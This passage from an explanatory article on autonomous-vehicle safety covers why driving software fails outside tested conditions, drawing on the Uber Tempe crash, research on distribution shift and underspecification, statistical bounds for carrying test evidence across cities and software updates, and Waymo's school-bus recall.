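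The proof assumes that the size of a scene's contribution is unrelated to whether the scene is dangerous, which Liu and Feng consider roughly true only early in training. Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers despite the curse of rarity, but the curse helps explain why the remaining failures are hard to find and fix.

### Who decides what counts as new?

All these estimates depend on how testers divide driving into types. Hauer and colleagues note that programs that sort scenes automatically can find different numbers of types in the same data, depending on how they measure similarity. The effect on the Good–Turing estimate can be extreme, as in these invented figures for the same 10,000 encounters.

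| How testers sort the encounters | Types seen exactly once | Estimated chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway or other road | 0 | 0% |
| By traffic situation | 40 | 0.4% |
| By traffic situation, weather, light and road layout | 900 | 9% |
| By the exact position and speed of everyone present | 10,000 | 100% |

None of these answers is wrong. No encounter counts as a surprise under the coarsest sorting, but every encounter does under the finest, even if the car handles it easily. Useful types would group situations that the software treats alike, but testers can't know which those are before they test.

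The right grouping can also change with the software. Hauer and colleagues describe a test in which a car moves into a gap between two others and gets too close to one of them. A new version of the software keeps a larger distance, so the gap is too small and the car stays in its lane. The same recorded scene then no longer tests lane changes.

Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflections of red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. A human driver would see a child, so testers who sort scenes by what people see would classify the scene as "child near the road" and count it as covered, even if the car's software didn't recognise the child.

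## Why do untested situations produce surprising behaviour?

A car that fails to recognise the child in the yellow raincoat may still behave safely if its software registers an unknown object in the road and brakes. If the software registers a reflection instead, the car may carry on at full speed. Some of the steps between the sensors and the brakes can turn a small error into a completely different action, which is why a car's performance can collapse just outside the conditions its testers tried instead of declining gradually.

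Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, contrast autonomous systems with anti-lock brakes, which compare an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold, so ordinary testing works well. A more advanced system combines readings from many sensors, models its surroundings and works out its own possible actions. A small change in input can then produce a large change in output, which a sample of tests can easily miss.

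### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at 44 mph on a regular test route, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The woman was crossing away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. Even within the software's braking limits, the car could have stopped in a little over 40 metres.

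The system classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the system expected it to stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions.

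| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None that crossed the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Along that lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
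| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The woman was walking across the road, but the system never predicted that she would cross. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her moving sideways. When it kept one class long enough to build up a new history, it used the goal assigned to that class and predicted that she would move along the lane. Neither a stationary object nor one moving along the next lane would get in the car's way, so these predictions gave the system no reason to brake. As with the towed pickup in Phoenix, the sensors detected the obstacle but the software predicted its path incorrectly.

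At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was too far into the lane for that, and the system detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as its designers had intended. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety procedures, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

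### A requirement nobody wrote

The software did not account for people crossing the road outside crosswalks, and it assigned no goal to pedestrians there. It could still have used the woman's speed and direction to predict that she was crossing, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during tests. But nobody had made handling jaywalkers a requirement for the software, and a test that checks software against its written requirements can't reveal that one is missing.

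Experience on the road had not revealed the gap either. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. They had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the test car, which suggested that the test cars drove cautiously.

After the crash, Uber added crossing mid-block to the goals its software could assign to a pedestrian, and made the system keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The second change is more useful because it also covers objects the software can't classify.

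### Sensible rules that fail together

The one-second wait was meant to prevent dangerous, violent braking for hazards that weren't there, which experimental software often detects. Under another rule, the car was to brake hard after the wait only if that could still prevent the crash. Either rule might be defensible alone, but together they meant that in the most urgent situations the car waited until it was too late to stop, and then didn't brake hard because it was too late.

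The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for deciding between two commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority, so that both could run at once.

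### When one metre decides

Uber's wait applied only above a threshold. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or about 0.71 g. (A second limit, on how quickly the braking could build up, is left out here for simplicity.)

Suppose that the car is travelling at 20 metres a second, or 45 mph, when it detects a stationary object in its lane. To stop within a distance *d*, it must brake at:

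braking needed = *v*² ÷ 2*d* = 400 ÷ 2*d*

If the object is 29 metres away, the answer is 6.9, so the car brakes at once and stops just in time. If the object is 28 metres away, the answer is 7.1, so the car waits. A second later it has covered 20 metres and has 8 left. It can no longer stop, so it slows gently and hits the object at over 40 mph.

A car without the two rules would brake as hard as the software allowed. It would also hit an object 28 metres away, but at only about 6 mph, and one 20 metres away at about 24 mph. Its performance declines gradually, so tests at a few distances give a fair idea of the results in between. With the two rules, testers could not tell from a result at 29 metres what would happen at 28.

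Anti-lock brakes also have a threshold, but it applies to a reading that engineers can easily vary in a test. Uber's threshold applied to a quantity calculated from an object's class, history and predicted path, so an error in any of these could move the quantity across the threshold.

### Other people react

Road users respond to what a driverless car does, and the car then responds to them. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, call the results emergent behaviour. Some of it, such as good teamwork, is desirable, and some is neither desirable nor expected. Porter and colleagues want testers to try out autonomous systems with people, in live exercises as well as in simulation.

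Suppose a driverless car arrives at a four-way stop just before a human driver does. Its software waits until every other vehicle has stood still for one second. The human driver expects the car to go first and, when it hasn't moved after half a second, rolls forward a little to find out what it is doing. The software detects the movement and restarts its count. The driver stops, waits another half second and rolls forward again. Eventually the driver gives up and goes, perhaps just as the software completes its count. This problem arises even though both behave cautiously, and a test with a simulated driver who always waits in turn would never reveal it.

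Other vehicles hit Uber test cars 33 times, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes. Some of those other drivers may have been surprised by braking they wouldn't have expected from a person. But the NTSB doesn't say so, and people often rear-end ordinary cars too.

### Confident and wrong

Uber's engineers wrote rules by hand to predict what a bicycle was likely to do. Many newer systems learn such predictions from recorded driving. According to Gadd's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, handwritten rules can be incomplete, and learned behaviour can go wrong because of incomplete training examples or distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use.

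Engineers might hope that a network would at least report low confidence when it meets something strange. Often it does, for example in fog. But many networks calculate their confidence by turning an internal score *s* into a probability:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*))

A score of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, 2 gives 88% and 6 gives 99.8%. The score measures how far an input lies from the boundary that the network has learned between, say, "road" and "obstacle". The formula doesn't measure how much the input resembles the training data, so a strange object can land far on the wrong side of the boundary and get a very high confidence. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a confident output may be wrong under distribution shift.

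*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested driving models in the CARLA simulator by blocking a road with a wall, in most cases one that carried a full-size photograph of a road. SimLingo, a model that combines vision with language, planned a path along the road in the photograph, correctly identified a vehicle in the picture, and drove into the wall. Another model, TransFuser++, also failed, although it has lidar, which measures distances with laser light and therefore detects a wall whatever is printed on it. On a road blocked by simulated vehicles instead of a wall, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed.

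A learned driver can also create its own distribution shift. If it learns by copying people, its training examples mostly show the positions that competent drivers get into. A small steering error takes it slightly outside those positions, where its next decision is likely to be worse, and the errors can compound. *LaWanle* (2026) describes this problem and cites tests modelled on European crash-safety scenarios, with a stopped, an oncoming or a crossing vehicle. Two well-known research models, UniAD and VAD, collided in 89% and 93% of runs. These situations are much harder than everyday driving, so the figures are a poor guide to how often the models would collide on an ordinary journey.

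### Equal scores, different models

Training may also not fully determine what a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data (examples set aside from the same source as the training data). They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions.

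Suppose that in all the training data, people cross only at striped crosswalks. A network adds up two clues, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the car brakes if the total is above 0.5:

total = *a* × (person) + *b* × (stripes), with *a* + *b* = 1

At a crosswalk with a person on it, the total is 1 whatever *a* and *b* are. On an empty road without stripes, it is 0. If the data contain only these two situations, every choice of *a* and *b* gets a perfect score on both the training data and the held-out data. If someone then crosses where there are no stripes, a network with *a* = 0.6 brakes and one with *a* = 0.4 doesn't, and nothing in the training data favours either.

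D'Amour and colleagues found this kind of divergence in real systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and patient records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. The models scored similarly on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which probe particular kinds of behaviour. Unsuitable training data alone would not explain these differences, because it should have made all the models fail in the same way.

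A later paper, *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), concludes that standard training can't guarantee good results on new kinds of data. Engineers have to add information about the task, for instance that stripes don't matter if there is a person in the road.

A common test in driving research has a similar blind spot. It compares a model's planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that removing the pedestrian from recorded scenes changed the average path error by at most 7 centimetres, so the test gives little indication of whether a model detected the pedestrian. In every model, making the scene look like night had a larger effect than removing the pedestrian.

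Figures in *RoCA* (2025) show that an average can hide a large difference between models. On a standard set of recordings, PARA-Drive and AD-MLP had the same path error, 0.66 metres, and almost the same collision rate, 0.26% and 0.28%. On a narrower set of targeted scenes, PARA-Drive's collision rate was 0.24% and AD-MLP's was 1.40%. The two models differ in design, not just in random seed, but someone who saw only the standard results would have thought them interchangeable.

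### Experiments in new places

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that was trained to find cars in lidar data recorded around Karlsruhe, in daylight and clear weather, then tested on data from Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. On the easiest cases, it scored 11.9 out of 100 for locating cars in three dimensions. The same network scored 85.3 when trained on the American data.

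Most of the drop occurred because American cars are bigger than German ones. The German-trained network usually found the cars but drew boxes that were too small. The scoring made this look worse, because a box counted as correct only if the volume it shared with the true box, divided by the total volume the two occupied, was above 0.7. A box inside the true one that is 10% too small in each dimension scores 0.9³, or 0.73, and passes. A box that is 12% too small scores 0.88³, or 0.68, and counts as a complete miss.

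When the researchers resized the cars in the German data to match the American average and trained the network further, the score rose to 53.3. Training it further on ten labelled American scenes instead raised the score to 70.9. The failure was abrupt, but it was fairly easy to reduce once the cause was known.

Newer experiments test whole driving models. *CityGen* (2026) points out that the standard test on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore, includes both cities in the training and test data, so it doesn't measure how a model performs in a new city. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate Boston drivers and tested it in nine-second simulated scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left. The model reached its goal in 42% of the scenes.

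The change of city explains only part of those failures. A model trained in the same way on 3,200 scenes from Singapore succeeded 55% of the time, so the change lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points. The Boston model left the road in 36% of the scenes, ran out of time in about 20%, and collided with other vehicles in 4%.

The researchers also moved a model from Singapore to Boston, and in one scene it controlled four cars. One drifted to the left, which would have been correct in Singapore, and hit an oncoming car head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three cars had collided, two had left the road and none had reached its goal.

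Gerstenecker and colleagues isolated the effect of a change more precisely by building 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The two routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one included something absent from the standard simulator, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or an animal in place of a pedestrian. They averaged the results over three random seeds, which matters because CARLA doesn't repeat exactly.

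| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |

The average drop was 22.8%, but the effects of individual changes varied widely. Stickers or snow on a stop sign made no difference to three of the four best models. But at a construction site, removing the traffic cones and leaving the large warning sign cut PlanT's combined score for driving quality and success from 100 to 0, even though PlanT gets the exact position of everything from the simulator and doesn't use cameras. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than a blocked lane. TransFuser++ relied on the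 warning sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was missing.

A person looking at these scenes would probably not have guessed which changes mattered. Porter and colleagues argue that testers can't make inferences about untested scenarios unless they know how a system reaches its decisions, and the cones are a good example.

### Would broader training or reasoning solve it?

These are research models, most of them trained on a narrow range of scenes. Many engineers expect the surprises to disappear with more varied training, and there is evidence to support this. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained driving models entirely in simulation, without human examples. They used real maps but randomised the traffic, the signals, and the vehicles' sizes and handling. The models drove in cities where they had not trained, and learned to keep left without being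 taught to.

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues got a similar benefit by letting their Boston model practise on a map of Singapore, with basic facts such as speed limits but no recordings of local drivers. Its success rate rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%. They also cite the British company Wayve, whose large models can drive in new cities without local training if the traffic is similar enough to that in their training data.

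However, the model improved much less in Singapore when Wang, Rahmani and colleagues gave it extra practice in Boston instead. Their simulator and Wu and colleagues' both supply the positions of roads and vehicles directly, so the models never interpret camera images and can't mistake a photograph for a road. But PlanT's trouble with the cones shows that a model can fail even with perfect information about positions.

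Driving models' success rates in unfamiliar simulated towns vary widely. In *CORAL* (2026), a model trained in one town succeeded on at least 68% of short routes in each of seven others, and on 94% in one of them, but the roads had no other traffic. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three methods had average success rates between 5.8% and 14.3% in four unseen towns. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but neither result suggests that a model that drives well in one town can be relied on to drive as well in another.

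A different approach is to let the model adapt while it drives. Fang and colleagues adjusted about 0.1% of a model's internal settings as new images came in. Increasing the model's confidence alone could have reinforced its mistakes, so the researchers also compared the car's predicted position with its actual one. Under severe disturbances such as fog and image noise, the method on average recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in collisions.

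Models that use language might do better because they can draw on general knowledge, such as what a wall is. The evidence so far is mixed. Orion, which includes a large language model, had the smallest drop in Gerstenecker and colleagues' test, but it succeeded on only about half of the familiar routes. SimLingo, which also uses language, had one of the largest drops. *DriveVLM-RL* compared three methods in unseen towns, and the one it is named after, which used a vision-language model in training, had the lowest success rate. Its collisions averaged 4.9 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for the other two. This doesn't by itself show that the model recognised the danger, because driving more slowly would also lower collision speeds.

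SimLingo can also describe in words what it is doing, which ought to help testers notice a misunderstanding. In one scenario, a small group of people walked along the lane ahead of the car. SimLingo slowed down but still hit them in 87% of runs, and it often described itself as following a car or a cyclist when neither was there.

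## How much test evidence carries over to a new place or new software?

A driving model that does well in Boston may leave the road in Singapore, but its Boston results still have some value because some situations come up in both cities. A statistician can sometimes calculate how much of the Boston evidence carries over. The answer depends heavily on how often each kind of situation occurred in the tests and how often it will occur in the new place.

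### A dry city's record in a rainy city

Suppose a driverless taxi completes 10,000 test trips without a failure, 9,900 of them in dry weather and 100 in rain. By the rule of three, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the taxi fails on fewer than 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%, of trips. The claim holds for a city with the same weather, where 1% of trips are in rain.

The operator then moves the taxi to a city where 30% of trips are in rain. The 100 rainy trips in its record show only that it fails on fewer than about 3% of such trips. If it did fail on 3% of them, and never in dry weather, it would fail on 0.3 × 3%, or 0.9%, of all trips there. The bound is now 30 times as high, although the taxi and its record are the same. There is no evidence in the record that the taxi is bad in rain, but it could be, and that hardly mattered in the first city because it seldom rained.

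If it also snows on 5% of trips in the new city, and the taxi has never driven in snow, the record sets no upper limit on its failure rate in snow. The taxi could fail on every snowy trip, so the upper bound on its failure rate across all trips can't be below 5%.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give a general formula for this problem. Let *n*ᵢ be the number of failure-free tests in condition *i*, *p*ᵢ the share of future trips in that condition, and α the chance of error, which is 0.05 at 95% confidence. Then:

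bound = largest value of (*p*ᵢ ÷ *n*ᵢ) × ln(1 ÷ α)

The logarithm is about 3. In the rainy city, dry weather gives 0.7 ÷ 9,900 × 3, or 0.02%, and rain gives 0.3 ÷ 100 × 3, or 0.9%, so the bound is 0.9%.

The formula uses the largest value instead of the sum because the clean record limits all the failure rates together. If the taxi fails on a fraction *q*ᵢ of trips in condition *i*, the chance of a clean record is about e^(−(*q*₁*n*₁ + *q*₂*n*₂ + …)). Failure rates that would make this chance less than 5% are too high to be plausible, so the total *q*₁*n*₁ + *q*₂*n*₂ + … can be at most about 3. If rain accounts for all of that total, the failure rate in rain can be as high as 3%, which adds 0.9% to the overall rate. If dry weather accounts for all of it, it adds only 0.02%, and any split between the two adds an amount in between.

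The old record is therefore equivalent to about 333 trips in the new city, 100 rainy and 233 dry. The other 9,667 dry trips don't lower the bound.

Like the basic bound, the formula holds only if the tests are independent and no failures were missed. It also assumes that each trip belongs to only one condition, and that the taxi fails as often in each condition in the new city as it did in the old one. This last assumption is harder to defend if the first city had drizzle and the second has downpours. Suppose only five of the 100 rainy trips were in heavy rain, and heavy rain accounts for 10% of trips in the new city. Counting heavy rain as a separate condition raises the bound to 0.1 ÷ 5 × 3, or 6%. (With so few tests, the formula gives too high a bound, and an exact calculation gives 4.5%.) The formula can't show whether heavy rain should be a separate condition.

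### Choosing tests for an unknown future

A tester who doesn't know where the taxi will work can run extra tests in the rarer conditions. With 2,900 more rainy trips, the operator could claim the original 0.03% in any city with up to 30% rain. The extra trips wouldn't improve the claim for the first city.

Bishop and Povyakalo consider a case with 3,000 tests in five classes, the rarest of which has only six tests. The upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.1% at 95% confidence. If the rarest class becomes more common by ten percentage points, the formula's bound rises 51-fold, to 5.1%, and the exact bound rises to 4.0%. Adding 300 tests to that class would limit the worst increase to a factor of about 2.3, because the next-rarest class would then produce the largest increase. Adding 300 tests to every class would preserve the original bound for any shift of up to ten points, but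 would require 50% more testing.

If the tester knows only that no condition will make up more than a share *p* of trips, each condition needs *p* ÷ target × ln(1 ÷ α) tests. For a target of 0.03% and ten conditions that could each make up as much as 30% of trips, each condition needs 3,000 tests, or 30,000 in all. With no limit on the shares, each condition needs 10,000 tests. Testing every condition this many times is feasible for ten types of weather but not for thousands of types of traffic scenario.

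Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to using a single accident rate per mile for a similar reason. Popov's model gives each operating condition its own risk, and treats both the risks and the frequencies of the conditions as uncertain. In some of the paper's invented examples, the predicted accident rate rises even though the car has had no accidents. This can happen, for example, when the driving shows that dangerous conditions are more common than the assessor had thought.

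### Counting how often the code runs

Testers can also divide the evidence by pieces of code instead of types of weather. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), Bishop proposed a way to do this for programs that still contain faults.

The method starts with a limit on the risk from any one fault. During testing, programmers will probably find and remove a fault that often causes failures, and a fault that rarely causes them adds little risk. If a fault causes a failure in a fraction λ of runs, the chance that it stays hidden for *T* test runs and then causes a failure on the next is λ(1 − λ)ᵀ. This chance is highest when λ = 1 ÷ (*T* + 1), and it is always below 1 ÷ (e*T*), where e is about 2.718. A program that started with *N* faults therefore has at most an *N* ÷ (e*T*) chance of failing on its next run. For ten faults and 10,000 test runs, that is about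 0.04%.

For a new use, Bishop multiplies the bound by a scale factor. This factor is the average, across all lines of code, of each line's execution frequency in the new use divided by its frequency in the tests. For example, a program might have an opening section and two branches, all the same length. In testing, 99% of runs took the first branch and 1% the second. If the new use splits runs evenly between the branches, the second runs 50 times as often as in testing and the first about half as often. The scale factor is then (1 + 0.5 + 50) ÷ 3, or about 17. If the tests had split runs evenly, the factor would be 1 however the new use split them.

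Bishop calls such an even-handed set of tests "fair". Ideally, the tests run each branch in proportion to the amount of code in it. Loops and shared subroutines make this practically impossible for a whole program, but testing its modules separately can help.

The method requires the tester to believe that every line is equally likely to contain a fault, and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its code runs. Bishop admits that the second belief can be challenged, since the same code may run just as often but on inputs more likely to trigger the fault. This is a serious problem for a neural network, which runs much the same code in sun and in rain. The network's scale factor would be about 1 in the rainy city, even though the bound based on weather rises 30-fold.

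### Why an update restarts the count

These methods all assume that the software stays the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) ties evidence to an "operational slice", a combination of software version and operating conditions. One example is version 5.2 driving in a city on a dry day, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres a second.

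On a strict reading, the evidence for version 5.2 does not apply to version 5.3, because a confidence bound applies to one failure rate and the new version may have a different one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) note in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions.

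Littlewood would restart the count after every fix. Simon Burton, a safety director at the car parts maker Bosch, argues in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that every change to the driving function or its environment sends the developer back to zero. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would take 69 weeks to cover the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation for deaths, so it would never finish if it got new software every two months and restarted the count each time.

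Salako and colleagues consider this rule too harsh. A small change can make a system far less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old evidence is still relevant, though it is hard to decide how relevant. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, a 2007 paper on engineering judgement, warns, however, that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the old data.

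Developers can recover some evidence with regression tests, by rerunning the old tests on the new version. A pass shows that the new software still handles those cases, but it is weak evidence about rare situations outside them. If an update adds a fault that affects one in 10,000 everyday driving scenarios, a random sample of 5,000 such scenarios has a 61% chance of missing it. Developers also can't estimate a failure rate from the results if the test set consists mostly of past failures, or if they adjusted the update until it passed.

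A fix can introduce a fault because the parts of a driving system depend on one another. Uber's one-second wait was meant to stop needless braking but also delayed braking that was needed. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes a less obvious case, studied in simulation. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used lidar to detect an imminent crash and brake. The researchers saved the network at several stages of training and ran each version through the same scenarios, with and without the monitor. They found that training the network further could make the monitor less effective.

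The likely reason is that a better-trained network causes fewer dangerous situations, but a larger share of them are of a kind the monitor can't handle. Suppose a network causes 100 dangerous situations over some distance and the monitor prevents 90 crashes, leaving 10. After more training, the network causes 40 over the same distance, but the monitor prevents 20 crashes, leaving 20. The car now crashes twice as often, but a developer who tested only the network would see the improvement and miss the extra crashes.

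### Building confidence from safe operation

Companies often start with a few self-driving cars and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out when this practice is justified. They estimate how likely the cars are to complete a limited amount of further driving without a mishap, rather than trying to prove that the failure rate is tiny. They then use each safe period to justify a longer one.

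The simplest version starts with a belief that the car has no dangerous faults at all. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of this at 90%, and the cars then drive a million miles without a mishap. The other 10% belongs to a faulty car, and the method assumes the worst kind. A very bad car would probably have failed already, and a very good one would be unlikely to fail soon. For a forecast of the next five million miles, the worst case is a car with about a 69% chance of surviving each million:

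- chance that the car is faultless, after the first million = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) ≈ 0.93
- chance that a faulty car survives five million more = 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.16
- chance of five million more miles without a mishap = 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.16 ≈ 0.94

Without the starting belief, a million miles without a mishap gave only a 50:50 chance of another million. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), the published version of the argument, lists how strong the belief must be for a 95% chance of no mishap.

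| Further driving, compared with the past | Starting belief needed |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as much | 50% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| 5 times as much | 92% |
| 10 times as much | 93% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

Much of the confidence in a short forecast comes from the record of safe driving, but nearly all the confidence in a very long one has to come from the belief held before that driving.

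A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. If a year of safe driving justifies five times that mileage in further driving, a fleet of constant size can run for five more years. If new cars join at a steady rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, so the same allowance lasts √6 − 1, or about 1.45, years.

The argument works only if the vehicles and the way people use them stay the same. Bishop and colleagues think this is realistic for a self-driving truck in a mine, but for cars on public roads it may be true only between upgrades. If the company can show that an upgrade did not reduce safety, it can count the old version's miles as the new version's, and any error will be on the cautious side.

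Few people would believe a complex car has no dangerous faults, but an assessor might believe its failure rate is too low to matter over the next few months. If the assessor is 80% sure of this and will accept a 10% chance of a mishap, one car that drives safely for a month can justify running three cars the following month. This argument fails after a single mishap, but Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, have since worked out the most cautious forecast for records that include failures.

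### Carrying old miles across a change

To use miles driven before a change as evidence, an assessor has to estimate how likely it is that the change did no harm. Salako and colleagues suggest basing this estimate on the track record of similar changes. The table gives some of the grounds they discuss and one doubt about the monitor from Terrosi and colleagues.

| Change | Why it should be no less safe | Why it might be |
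|---|---|---|
| Engineers fix known faults | Those failures should stop | A fix can add a new fault |
| A team rewrites the software with better methods | Such methods usually leave fewer faults | The new program may be an unlucky exception |
| Engineers add an independent safety monitor | It should prevent some of the old failures | Its sudden braking may cause other crashes |
| The system moves to an easier environment | Fewer difficult situations arise | Testers may have misjudged what is difficult |

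In one of their examples, a car moves from City A to City B. As in Zhao and colleagues' calculation, the assessor starts out 90% sure that the car's death rate is 100 times lower than the human rate, in this case in each city, and wants to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If the human rate is rounded to 1 death per 100 million miles and there is no evidence from City A, the car has to drive about 75 million miles in City B without a death.

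If the assessor is only 80% sure that City B is no more dangerous for the car than City A, the miles from City A don't help. If the assessor is 95% sure, they can help. By the method's formula, 460 million clean miles in City A would then reduce the miles required in City B to about 17 million. But ten billion clean miles in City A would raise the requirement to about 112 million, more than if the car had never driven in City A.

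This odd result comes from the 5% chance that City B is worse. The assessor hasn't said when City B would be worse, so the method assumes the worst case, which is that this happens when the car is almost perfect in City A. A better record in City A makes that case more likely.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid the problem by requiring the stronger belief that the chance the change did no harm is the same however safe the car was before. This may be reasonable for an added safety monitor. It is much harder to defend for an update that makes the car merge faster, because that update isn't meant to improve safety.

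Even then, until the new version has driven, the assessor's guaranteed confidence in it can't exceed their confidence that the change did no harm. If that is 95%, an unlimited clean record for the old version leaves the assessor 95% sure of the new one. With the same targets as in the City B example, reaching 99% would take 167 million clean miles by the new version, only 75 million fewer than the 242 million needed with no old record.

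These calculations cover a single change, while a driverless car may get many updates. If each of ten updates independently has a 95% chance of doing no harm, the chance that all ten are harmless is about 60%. A later update might repair damage from an earlier one, but it might instead be meant to improve speed or comfort. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave sequences that mix these kinds of changes to future work.

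## How have deployed driverless cars failed after passing their tests?

In August 2025, Waymo released driving software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Nobody intended the update to change how the company's taxis treated school buses, but some taxis began driving past buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Several other faults have been discovered only after a developer had judged its cars ready for the road. Most of the recent cases involve Waymo, which has the largest driverless fleet in the United States.

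Much of the public evidence comes from software recalls, in which a company formally notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, that its software has a safety defect. The cars usually stay in service and get the fix through a remote update.

### School buses

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Waymo's taxis slowed or stopped for such buses but set off again too soon. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the August update, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road.

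The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first violation that Waymo traced to it came on 22 September. Engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such violations. They validated a correction and installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before Waymo decided on the recall in December. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The violations happened on ordinary city streets, in conditions in which the cars were allowed to drive.

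The August update may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six violations there since May, which suggests that at least one came before the update. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a taxi stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus and down its whole left side, close to children getting off. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

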